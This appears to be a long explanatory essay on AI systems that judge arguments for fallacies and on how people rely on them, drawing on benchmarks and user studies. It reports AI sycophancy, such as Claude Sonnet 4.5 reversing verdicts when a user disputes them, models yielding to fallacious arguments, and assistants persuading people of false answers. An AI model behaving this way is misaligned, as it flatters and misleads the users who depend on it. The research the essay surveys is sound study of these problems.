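Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict five times as often when the same argument came from a user disputing that verdict. Suttle and Lillis see this as sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. All four Claude set-ups showed it, but GPT-5.1 changed its verdict less often when the argument came as a user's reply. If a judge gives way after a user argues with it, that may therefore not show that the user's objection was good. Submitting the objection in a new conversation is a better test.

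A judge could also adjust its first rating to suit the user. The user can check this by saying "I support the 20 mph limit" in one conversation and "I oppose it" in another, and asking for a rating of the same argument in both. Testing both sides matters because agreement with one may just reflect the model's own opinion. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with cat lovers in every trial and with dog lovers in 95% of them, which is sycophancy. It agreed with 85% of statements on one side of the vegetarianism question and none on the other, which looks more like a fixed view. It never agreed with a false claim about the earth's shape. Those tests measured agreement with opinions, and ratings of arguments may be easier or harder to sway.

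### Naming a fallacy and resisting one

A model that can name a fallacy may still be persuaded by it. Asking a model to name a fallacy tells it that the argument may be flawed. In a debate, it has to notice the flaw unprompted while considering whether the conclusion is true. A model can also reject a bad argument without finding the mistake in it. For example, a model that knows oxygen is the most abundant element in the earth's crust can reject an argument that silicon is.

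LoFa, the benchmark in *Truth or Sophistry?*, measures resistance with 1,952 factual questions and about ten fallacious arguments for a wrong answer to each. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question. If it is wrong, the test ends.
2. The model sees the false claim without any argument. If it accepts the claim, the test ends.
3. The model sees up to three fallacious arguments for the claim and answers the question again after each one.

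The score is the share of cases reaching the third step in which the model never switches to the wrong answer. If 700 cases reach that step and the model holds out in 560, it scores 80%. Expressing uncertainty counts as holding out. These are the scores on one of LoFa's four sets of questions:

| Model | All ten fallacies | Appeal to authority | Equivocation (using a word in two senses) |
|---|---|---|---|
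| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 42% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70% | 81% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 39% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 74% | 92% |

Larger Llama models were misled less often overall, but equivocation usually misled even the largest. GPT-4 scored lowest on appeals to authority, at 39%, and between 71% and 79% on the other three sets. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its scores for most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, but its score for appeals to authority fell by about 2 points.

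LoFa's arguments mix real facts with invented ones, so a model may give in because of the false evidence rather than the fallacy. Comparing each argument with one that used the same false evidence without the fallacy would separate the two effects. The models are also old. The researchers ran the OpenAI ones between May and July 2025, when GPT-4 was already dated.

The legal study tested newer models, and the best of them were much harder to persuade. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7% of its verdicts when given an opposing argument in a new conversation. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the legal arguments weren't deliberately fallacious and the cases had no agreed answer.

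### Checking the judge's answers against each other

Some errors can be detected without changing the argument. The probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability of either one alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Suppose a judge gives a 30% chance that the council will lower the speed limit on Station Road, and a 40% chance that it will lower the limit and accidents will fall. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, whatever the council does.

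ACCoRD, one of the tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies this idea to philosophical and other conceptual questions. Separate copies of a model answer related questions, and the test checks whether their answers are consistent. According to Cooper and colleagues, language models wrote nearly 14,000 such checks of 18 types, covering probabilities and orders of preference. Only the 567 that the researchers themselves approved count towards the index. In August 2026, even the best models were far from perfectly consistent.

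Contradictory answers are a good reason to distrust a judge on that subject, but consistency is a weaker reason to trust it. A judge that gave every claim a probability of 50% would never violate the rule about A and B, but its answers would be useless.

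## Measuring whether people reason better or only defer

Suppose a machine judge passes all these tests, and a website shows its verdicts to readers. If some readers then change their minds, a survey of their opinions can't show whether they saw what is wrong with an argument or only deferred to the machine.

### What a study can measure

Say the website tells readers that Max Hall's argument about the climate is a fallacy. Researchers could measure five outcomes:

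| Outcome | Example question | What a change shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Are humans causing the warming? | The verdict moved people | Whether they had a good reason to move |
| Certainty | How sure are you? | The verdict made people more or less confident | Whether they are right more often |
| Rating of the argument | How good is Hall's argument? | People applied the verdict to the argument | Whether they see the flaw or are repeating the verdict |
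| Accuracy with the verdict visible | Is this argument a fallacy? | How well people and the machine do together | Whether people contributed anything |
| Accuracy later, without the machine | Is this new argument a fallacy? | What people can do alone | Whether they do it outside a test |

Opinion is especially easy to misread. Hall's conclusion is true, so the best response to the verdict is to rate the argument lower and keep the same opinion.

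Confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss a science or logic question with a language model that argued against their answer. The model was right about half the time. The students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while the share with the right answer went from 51% to 47%.

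### How accuracy can rise while judgment collapses

Here is an invented example. People decide whether arguments are fallacies, and alone they are right 60% of the time. A machine is right 80% of the time. With its verdicts on the screen, people score 90% on the arguments that the machine gets right and 20% on those that it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

People's accuracy rose from 60% to 76%, but they now accept 90% of the machine's correct verdicts and 80% of its wrong ones, so they hardly distinguish between them. If they were equally accurate before on the arguments the machine judges correctly and those it misjudges, their accuracy on the misjudged ones has fallen from 60% to 20%.

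Another group could reach the same 76% by scoring 80% where the machine is right and 60% where it is wrong. These people accept some help and lose nothing when the machine errs. If both groups treated the verdicts of a worse machine in the same way, their results would diverge:

| Machine's accuracy | Group that mostly defers | Group that keeps its own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 76% |
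| 60% | 62% | 72% |
| 40% | 48% | 68% |

Once the machine's accuracy drops below about 57%, the deferring group would do better without it.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that overall accuracy can't separate people who reason better from people who only defer, and their own experiment is an example. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photos and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the AI more, although it was no more likely to be right. Written explanations improved people's accuracy because they made people follow the AI more often, and it was usually right. The explanations didn't help people spot its errors.

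The goal is appropriate reliance: following the machine when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). By this definition, someone who accepts every verdict of a very accurate machine is only complying, even though they get good results.

### Designs that separate reasoning from deference

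A machine that is right 80% of the time makes about four mistakes in 20 arguments, which is too few to study. Researchers therefore plant wrong verdicts, ideally choosing at random which arguments get one. Otherwise, the machine's mistakes may fall on arguments that people also find hard. In the invented example, people might have scored 65% alone where the machine was right and 40% where it was wrong, which still averages 60%. The verdicts would then have lowered their score on the machine's errors by 20 points instead of 40.

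Recording each person's answer before and after they see the verdict shows who changed their mind. Researchers can count how often people who started out wrong switched to a correct verdict, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite a wrong one. People who only defer will do the first often and the second rarely. But committing to an answer first may make people think harder than they normally would.

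Some studies compare a bare verdict, such as "this is a fallacy", with the same verdict plus reasons. If both change people's answers equally, the reasons made no difference. But a bare verdict can still prompt someone to reread the argument and find the flaw, so researchers also need to include some wrong verdicts. People who reread the argument should be more likely to reject those than people who defer.

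Researchers can also change the stated source. If one group is told that a verdict comes from an AI and another is told that the same words come from a logic teacher, any difference between the groups is due to the label. Comparing real AI and human advisers doesn't isolate the label, because their arguments may also differ. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, but the AI may have argued better.

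The strictest design tests people on new arguments, without the machine, days or weeks after they used it. The arguments have to be new because people may remember the verdicts on old ones. The study also needs a comparison group that practised without the machine, since practice alone can improve scores.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short rationale. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

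| Correct answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third study, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, payment for correct answers and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first study, people opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of that influence, and it includes people who never opened the chat. Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident overall (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

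Payment and feedback made people more careful. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the control group. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still scored 19 points lower than when they worked alone, compared with 12 points lower in the control group. That difference is within the margin of error, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that wrong answers did less harm. Much of the improvement may have come from people trying harder on every puzzle.

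Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback separately. In their third experiment, 420 students received advice on five questions. An AI assistant was either right or wrong on all of the first four, and only some students learned the correct answers as they went along. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a sentence stating its answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer:

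| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The assistant's record made no significant difference when students got no feedback. Students who got feedback learned to distrust a bad assistant, but if the assistant's record had been perfect, they were more likely to be misled by its next error.

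The conversations changed far more answers than the bare statements did, so the assistant's reasons, rather than deference, convinced many students of a false answer. A study that only separates deference from good reasoning would miss this effect. The result also means that adding reasons to a wrong verdict can make it more harmful.

Students resisted false arguments more often than true ones when they felt confident about the question. In the first two experiments, the first conversation was about such a question. When the assistant disagreed with the student, it persuaded the student 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the questions students felt least sure about, false arguments worked as well as true ones. Students apparently needed some knowledge of the subject to notice a bad argument.

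People can also decline to answer a hard question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones made them consult the AI slightly less, but they still rarely said "I don't know".

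### Explanations, sources and forced pauses

People might reject more wrong verdicts if they could check them easily. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions after seeing an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
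|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

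People did reject wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also listed Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five earlier studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. This is discouraging for machine judges of arguments. Although a reader can easily check a quotation, such as whether the Mill Lane commenter really said "every", checking whether the premises are sufficient takes about as much work as judging the argument from scratch.

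Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which tries to stop people from accepting advice automatically by making them wait for it or give their own answer first. According to *AI Watchdog*, this reduces over-reliance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three versions of it failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which forcing made over-reliance worse. Microsoft's design guide *AI-framed questioning*, which suggests turning a verdict on an argument into a question, also warns that such measures can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users.

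### Accuracy after the machine is gone

High scores with a machine's help are a poor guide to what people have learned. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant while they practised fractions, then removed it without warning. Those participants solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. This gap is probably inflated, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with an AI could pass that check by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a test taken before the practice, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

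In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The groups had done about equally well before the practice. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to learn.

All of these tests came immediately after the practice, so a few minutes of poor performance may reflect the surprise of losing a tool. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for longer. In three sessions over four weeks, they judged whether news items were real. Discussing an item with an AI raised their accuracy on it by about 21 points. The researchers had removed every item that the AI got wrong, so simply agreeing with it would also have raised their accuracy.

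After each discussion, participants judged new items alone. Their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and the whole decline came from fake items. Rani and colleagues conclude that the AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. The evidence for lasting harm is weak, because scores at the start of each session, before participants used the AI that day, fell by a statistically insignificant 6.8 points. Tiredness or boredom could explain some of the larger drop, but we can't tell how much without a comparison group that never used AI. The study is better evidence that people didn't learn, since their accuracy alone didn't improve after weeks of mostly successful corrections.

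### When deference is rational

Deferring to a machine can be reasonable. Patients follow doctors without being able to check the diagnosis, and most would do worse if they diagnosed themselves. Shaw and Nave accept that surrendering to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the philosophical argument for deferring to AI. If a source is reliably more accurate than you, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, because mixing in your own judgment risks making you less accurate. Some philosophers conclude that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, a view called preemptionism.

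The invented example supports this argument. Measured by accuracy, the people in it deferred too little. They rejected 12 of 100 verdicts, of which 8 were right and 4 were wrong, so they reached 76% instead of the 80% they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

Lange rejects preemptionism and argues that the machine's verdict should count as one reason alongside the user's own. The two views often recommend the same answer but different levels of certainty. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time and the machine 80%, their errors are independent, and the only answers are "fallacy" and "no fallacy". They disagree when only the machine is right (0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases) or only the user is (0.2 × 0.6 = 12%). The machine is therefore right in 32 of 44 disagreements, or 73%. When they agree, they are right 86% of the time. The user should accept the machine's answer in both cases, but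 with less certainty after a disagreement. Someone who ignored their own view, as preemptionism recommends, would be 80% sure every time.

By the same calculation, a reader does better to overrule the machine only on questions where the reader is right more than 80% of the time. A local resident who knows that the council has refused every similar request might meet that standard for the argument about café tables. Lange lists this kind of independent knowledge as one of four reasons not to defer. The others are that the question lies outside the field in which the machine has proved reliable, that there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, and that an equally reliable authority disagrees.

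The case for deference depends on conditions that often hold when patients defer to doctors but often don't when people defer to a machine judge. One is that people know how accurate the source is on the question at hand. Doctors' licences and track records give patients some evidence of this. But a language model that scores almost perfectly on syllogisms could still be wrong about most of the fallacies it flags on a news site.

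This condition also complicates the film experiments, because whether it is sensible to trust a source depends on what people have reason to believe about it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, since the AI was nearly always wrong. But they also found that several leading models often answered most of the film questions correctly, so participants familiar with such models had some grounds for trust. The jump in confidence is harder to defend, since participants had no evidence about how well this AI answered such questions.

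Users also need to find out about errors. A reader who dismisses a good argument because of a false flag may never learn that the flag was wrong, whereas a patient who doesn't recover goes back to the doctor. When students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues got no feedback, they followed an assistant with a record of errors as readily as one with a perfect record. Lange adds that AI systems show little hesitation or self-doubt, and that their general success can lead users to assume the machine has already considered everything the users themselves know.

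Finally, deference is reasonable only if people don't need the skill themselves. Patients don't have to learn to diagnose illness, but a student who copies correct verdicts in a critical-thinking course doesn't learn what the course is meant to teach. Someone deciding whether to trust a single article may not need the skill either. But if readers stop judging arguments themselves altogether, they will find it harder to notice when the machine is wrong.

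## Showing readers a verdict on someone else's argument

Whether readers check a verdict or just accept it may depend on how it looks on the page. Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!*, a magazine summary of an experiment at MIT, quotes one of the arguments that participants had to judge: violent video games cause aggression, because one player stabbed another after losing at the game Counter-Strike. A program that classifies this as a hasty generalization could present its verdict in at least five forms:

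| Form | What the reader sees | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Hasty generalization" | work out what the label means and whether it fits |
| Label with explanation | "Hasty generalization: one stabbing can't show what games do to players in general" | check the explanation |
| Highlight | the sentence about the stabbing, in colour | find out what is wrong with it |
| Question | "Does one stabbing show what games do to players in general?" | answer it |
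| Tutoring dialogue | questions and objections that respond to the reader's replies | defend the argument or give it up |

The forms lower in the table leave readers more to do, but they aren't more likely to be right, because all five depend on the same detector. If it wrongly flags a good argument, even a question about that argument suggests a flaw.

### Questions compared with explanations

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known comparison of questions with explanations, an MIT experiment in which 204 people read statements on socially divisive topics and judged whether the reasoning was logically valid. Some participants got no feedback, some got an explanation from an AI system that was always correct, and some got the same information phrased as a question.

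In one item, reproduced in Microsoft's design guide, the statement is that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. The AI's question is whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too. An explanation of the same flaw might read, "This is invalid, because the failure of one bill doesn't show that every other measure would fail."

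People who got questions recognized flawed statements significantly more often than people who got explanations or no feedback. The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that questions made people more eager to check other sources before deciding. For the video game argument, Business Digest reports that half the participants accepted the reasoning when they saw it as a statement, while 70% spotted the generalization when they saw a question. The magazine doesn't specify whether the first group also saw an explanation, so we can't tell from these figures how much better the question worked than an explanation.

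Danry and colleagues think questions work because readers have to compare the premise with the conclusion to answer them, whereas they can agree with an explanation without thinking about it. Alternatively, the question may give the verdict away. Hardly anyone would answer "yes" when asked whether the failure of one bill means all the others will fail, so participants could learn to reject any statement that came with such a question. The system was always correct, so this habit would always have given them the right answer. To see whether participants were thinking about the argument or following the hint, researchers could include some misleading questions, just as they include wrong verdicts to detect deference.

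The improvement was in recognizing flawed statements, which could also come from greater suspicion of everything. Suppose questions had this effect on readers who judge equal numbers of good and bad arguments:

| Invented example | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad arguments rejected | 60% | 75% |
| Good arguments accepted | 80% | 65% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 70% |

These readers catch more bad arguments, but only because they reject more arguments of every kind. Testing whether a website's questions help therefore requires measuring accuracy on good arguments as well.

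Questions can also be badly worded. As Business Digest quotes it, the question about video games was whether *anyone* who plays a violent game will be aggressive. The original claim was only that such games cause aggression, which could be true without every player being affected, just as smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it. A reader who correctly answers "no" has rejected a stronger claim than the one in the statement. Using "anyone" here is the same error as adding "every" to the comment about Mill Lane.

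The question about the Equality Bill has a different problem. Britain never repealed the resulting law, the Equality Act 2010. That doesn't matter in a test of logic, where people take the premises as given. But a reader on a news site could answer the question correctly and still come away believing the law had been repealed.

Danry and colleagues published the study in April 2023, before any of today's leading models existed. The age of the technology matters less than usual because the feedback in the experiment was always correct, regardless of how good models were at the time. Better models would bring real tools closer to the experiment's conditions. A bigger concern is that people now have years of experience with chatbots and may react differently from the participants to being questioned by one.

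### Later evidence on hints and questions

The more recent *Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection* (Kutepova and Al-Khatib, 2025) tested a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that offered hints and clarifications but was told not to reveal the answer. First, 60 students and recent graduates in the Netherlands judged ten short texts each, seven of them fallacious, and explained their answers without the chatbot. Another 20 people then judged the same texts with it. The F1 score was 0.76 without the chatbot and 0.90 with it.

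The chatbot may have contributed little to the second group's better results. The researchers admitted people to that group only if they had a strong record on earlier tasks, so the group might have done better even without its help.

A high F1 was also easy to reach because seven of the ten texts were fallacious. Someone who called all ten fallacious would have 100% recall and 70% precision. That gives an F1 of 0.82, higher than the score of the people who worked alone. Someone who caught all seven fallacies but also flagged half of the good arguments would reach 0.90, the score of the group with the chatbot. Kutepova and Al-Khatib report that both groups had trouble recognizing non-fallacious texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether hints help people tell good arguments from bad ones or only lead them to flag more arguments.

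The fallacies and the good arguments also came from different collections, so participants could have sorted many of the texts by style. The fallacies were from LOGIC, the dataset of quiz questions, and one reads like a joke about a student who got "all these facts" from a television program. The good arguments were sober sentences about topics such as vaccination and online shopping.

In their four-week study of news items, Rani and colleagues used a language model to sort the AI's conversational moves into 21 strategies, then correlated each strategy with how well people recognized fake items. People whose conversations contained guiding questions tended to be more accurate before they received any help (a correlation of 0.46). People did worse if the AI had given away the answer at the start (−0.31) or compared the item with known facts (−0.40). MIT Media Lab also reports that focused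 questions were associated with better performance once people no longer had the AI's help, and suggests that systems that guide people's reasoning may be better for learning than "authoritative answer machines".

The correlations fit that suggestion, but they could also arise if questions taught people nothing. The AI had instructions to persuade participants who had judged an item wrongly and to reinforce the view of those who had judged it correctly. Making more mistakes would therefore have led participants to see more facts and direct answers. During the conversations, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy (−0.18). To settle the matter, researchers could assign some people to an AI that only asks questions and others to one that only gives answers, then test both groups on new items.

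### Iffy-Or-Not

Outside an experiment, nobody tells readers which arguments to judge. Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025), in *Iffy-Or-Not*, describe a browser extension that works on whatever discussion the user is reading. A language model scans the page and highlights passages that it considers fallacious. The user can then do several things:

- **Read the explanation:** Pointing at a highlight brings up the reason for it.
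- **Search:** A magnifying-glass button offers search queries about the passage, along with summaries of what they find on the web.
- **Discuss:** A speech-bubble button offers questions that challenge the passage. Users can post answers and vote on them.
- **Add a highlight:** Users can mark a passage themselves and give a reason.

One of the researchers' design goals was to help users reach their own conclusions instead of having the AI decide what is true. The search queries and questions fit this goal, but the highlights fit it less well, because labelling a passage with the name of a fallacy is already a verdict on the argument, even if it isn't a verdict on the claim.

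In a technical test, the language model classified fallacies with an average accuracy of 84%, and Lim and colleagues included this figure in the description that users saw. Telling users about errors is good practice, but they may take the figure to mean that 84% of the highlights are right. On a page with few fallacies, the true share could be far lower.

Eighteen people then used the extension in an online forum and gave interviews. They became more attentive to the comments and more cynical about them. Some said the suggested searches matched or improved on what they already had in mind, and that the questions broadened their perspective. Others disliked the extension because it interfered with what they wanted from the forum or with how they preferred to think. Participants also noticed that it missed some problems and got others wrong.

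Greater attention is promising, since most ways to catch a bad argument begin with reading it carefully. Cynicism is more worrying because a user who trusts every comment less, like the suspicious readers in the invented example, will reject more good arguments as well as more bad ones. Interviews can't show whether attention or cynicism has the larger effect. A direct test would have users rate comments with and without the extension, using comments whose quality experts had already judged.

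Lim and colleagues also discuss how the extension could backfire. Users might rely on it too much or feel overwhelmed by information. They might also assume that comments without a highlight are sound, which researchers call the implied truth effect. If a detector catches 80% of fallacies, readers may trust the other 20% more than they would if nothing were highlighted. Highlighting more passages would reduce this problem but would also flag more good arguments.

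### LFTutor

A tutoring dialogue demands the most of readers, and it is meant to teach them to eventually manage without the tool. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LFTutor, a tutor that debates a fallacious text with someone who believes it. The argument in the paper's example is that a candidate is unfit for office because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. Its weak point is the unstated premise that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate.

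LFTutor uses the Socratic method, in which a teacher asks questions that lead students to find the flaws in their own reasoning. It processes each reply from the student in four steps:

1. It compares the reply with a list of the points on which student and tutor have disagreed so far. It adds any new disagreement to the list. If the student is only repeating an old example or assumption, it asks for a new one and skips the next two steps.
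2. It identifies what the student needs. The student may want the flaw explained, or the student's argument may lack evidence, lack a link between the evidence and the claim, or be complete but illogical.
3. It picks the matching response, which is to explain, ask for evidence, challenge the assumption or refute the argument. If several would fit, it picks the earliest in that order.
4. It writes the response, and a second language model checks that it follows the chosen strategy and stays on topic.

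For instance, a student might defend the argument by saying that close friends influence each other. The tutor could then ask for a case where the friend's actions directly harmed the candidate's performance.

The researchers added this structure because an ordinary language model made a poor tutor in a pilot study, where GPT-4o played both teacher and student. In 60% of the dialogues the teacher repeated the student's points without adding anything, in 53% it never explicitly challenged the student, and in 35% it strayed from the fallacy, for example by proposing solutions to the political issue. In 90% it relied on a single strategy, suggesting that the student consider the broader context and balanced perspectives.

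In Shi and colleagues' automatic evaluation of LFTutor, language models played the students, using passages from US presidential debates, and another model scored how often each tutor avoided faults like those in the pilot study. In their human evaluation, 20 people talked with LFTutor and then rated it against ordinary language models. LFTutor scored highest in both.

The automatic scores and the ratings assess how well LFTutor teaches, but neither measures whether a learner can judge new arguments without help. A simulated student can't learn anything that helps a person later, and people can enjoy a challenging conversation without getting better at judging arguments. The aim is plausible, since Rani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which lessons on informal fallacies made people better at detecting fake news. To find out whether the dialogue adds anything, researchers could give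 some people LFTutor and others an ordinary lesson, then test both groups alone a few weeks later.

The tutor's persistence could become a weakness outside the laboratory. Shi and colleagues count it as a fault if the tutor changes its position, because language models often give in to bad arguments. This makes sense when the text is fallacious, as their design assumes. But detectors often flag good arguments, and a tutor that starts from such a mistake would keep pressing a student who is right. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations misled more people than bare answers did, so a persistent tutor with a wrong verdict could do more harm than a wrong label.

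Even when the verdict is right, the student may improve the argument during the debate. In the example, the student replies that the candidate's own problems came to light after the friend's scandals. If that is true, it is a much better reason to doubt the candidate. A good tutor should accept it as a new argument while still rejecting the old one.

### Rejecting an argument without rejecting its conclusion

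The student in that example can give up an argument and still reasonably keep the belief. The conclusion may be true anyway, as with Max Hall's argument about the climate, and most people have more than one reason for what they believe.

Probability theory shows how much a belief should change. Odds of 2 to 1 that a claim is true mean a probability of 2/3. When new evidence arrives, the odds should change as follows:

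new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose Ann and Ben both read the argument about the Counter-Strike stabbing and treat it as evidence that doubles the odds that video games cause aggression. Ann had no opinion beforehand, while Ben already had good evidence that they do. Both then learn that a single stabbing is almost as likely whether or not games cause aggression in general, so the ratio in the formula is close to 1 and the argument should have barely changed their odds.

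| Probability that violent games cause aggression | Before the argument | After the argument | After learning that it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Ben | 90% | 95% | 90% |

Both respond correctly, but Ann's belief falls by 17 points and Ben's by only 5. A third reader who never gave the stabbing any weight should not change their belief at all. In a study that measured only opinions, the label might seem to have failed with Ben and the third reader, although all three understood it equally well.

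Readers can also change their minds too much. If Ann dropped to 20%, she would be treating a bad argument for the claim as evidence against it, a mistake logicians call the argument from fallacy. This mistake is tempting when a warning appears beside the claim itself, because readers can take "fallacy" to mean "false".

A bad argument is sometimes weak evidence against its conclusion. If a well-funded campaign against violent games has searched for years and its best evidence is one stabbing, we have reason to suspect that better evidence doesn't exist. A bad argument in an anonymous comment is weaker evidence, because most commenters haven't looked for the best argument. Iffy-Or-Not and LFTutor are meant to combat misinformation, and they would do so most effectively if arguments for false claims contained more fallacies than arguments for true ones. Even then, a fallacy in one comment would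 be only a slight reason to doubt its conclusion.

### What happens to belief

There is little direct evidence on how fallacy labels affect belief in an argument's conclusion, but other kinds of labels have been studied. Lim and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which an AI rated the credibility of social media posts. Users tended to adopt its ratings even when their own judgment had been right and the AI's was wrong. If readers respond to fallacy labels in the same way, some will abandon true beliefs because a bad argument for them was correctly flagged. However, a credibility rating is meant to change what people believe about a post, and readers may understand that a fallacy label has a different purpose.

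Other studies suggest that criticizing people's reasons changes their beliefs less than giving them contrary evidence does. Rani and colleagues describe experiments by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot replied to people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 22%, but the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. In Rani and colleagues' own study, the AI supported its case with facts from a web search, and people who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. The calculation for Ann and Ben suggests that a fallacy label, which offers no such facts, should have less effect, because exposing a bad argument only removes support for a claim, while counterevidence makes the claim less likely.

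People may also keep a belief when they shouldn't. Psychologists have found that false information continues to influence people's reasoning after they learn that it is false, which they call the continued influence effect. According to Rani and colleagues, a correction works better if it offers another explanation in place of the false information. Ann might accept that the stabbing proves nothing and still feel that games are dangerous, because the story was vivid and nothing has replaced it. Her opinion would then look as stable as Ben's, even though she lacks the evidence he has.

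Before building Iffy-Or-Not, Lim and colleagues ran a small study that shows how hard it is to measure such effects. Twelve students chose a Reddit discussion on a subject such as whether employers treat ex-convicts unfairly, and rated their own position from 1 to 7. They rated it again after reading the opening post, and again after reading seven comments. They then had a short lesson on judging arguments, reread the comments, and gave a final rating. Their positions differed significantly between the opening post and the first reading of the comments, before the lesson. Everyone got the lesson, so any later change could equally have come from rereading the comments.

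A better experiment would include good and bad arguments for both true and false conclusions, and show the labels to only half the readers. Before any label appears, each reader would state how likely they think the conclusion is, and how likely they would think it was without the argument. The second number is where a reader's belief should end up after learning that the argument is worthless. Readers who fall below it are treating "fallacy" as "false", and readers who stay above it either haven't accepted the verdict or are still influenced by an argument they have rejected. Asking them to rate the argument would separate those two groups.

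## Giving people feedback on the arguments they write

A reader who learns that a stranger's argument is weak can simply move on. A writer who learns the same about their own argument has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the person who wrote the comment about Mill Lane gets a question before posting it: "Why would Mill Lane's shops suffer as the bakery did?" The writer could respond in at least five ways:

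| Response | Effect on the text | Effect on the writer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Adds that Mill Lane's chemist serves people who can't walk far | better argument, if true | none |
| Asks only that the council consult the shops first | better argument for a weaker claim | more moderate |
| Drops the bakery and insults the council | worse argument | none |
| Pastes in a smoother paragraph that the machine wrote | reads better | none |
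| Decides that the closure is a good idea | no comment to post | reversed |

A writer's text and view can change separately, so a study that measures only one can miss most of the feedback's effect. A better text is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the machine may have written the improvement. Unlike readers, writers know what they meant, so they can correct the machine if it misreads the comment as a claim about all streets. But they also have more reason to defend the argument.

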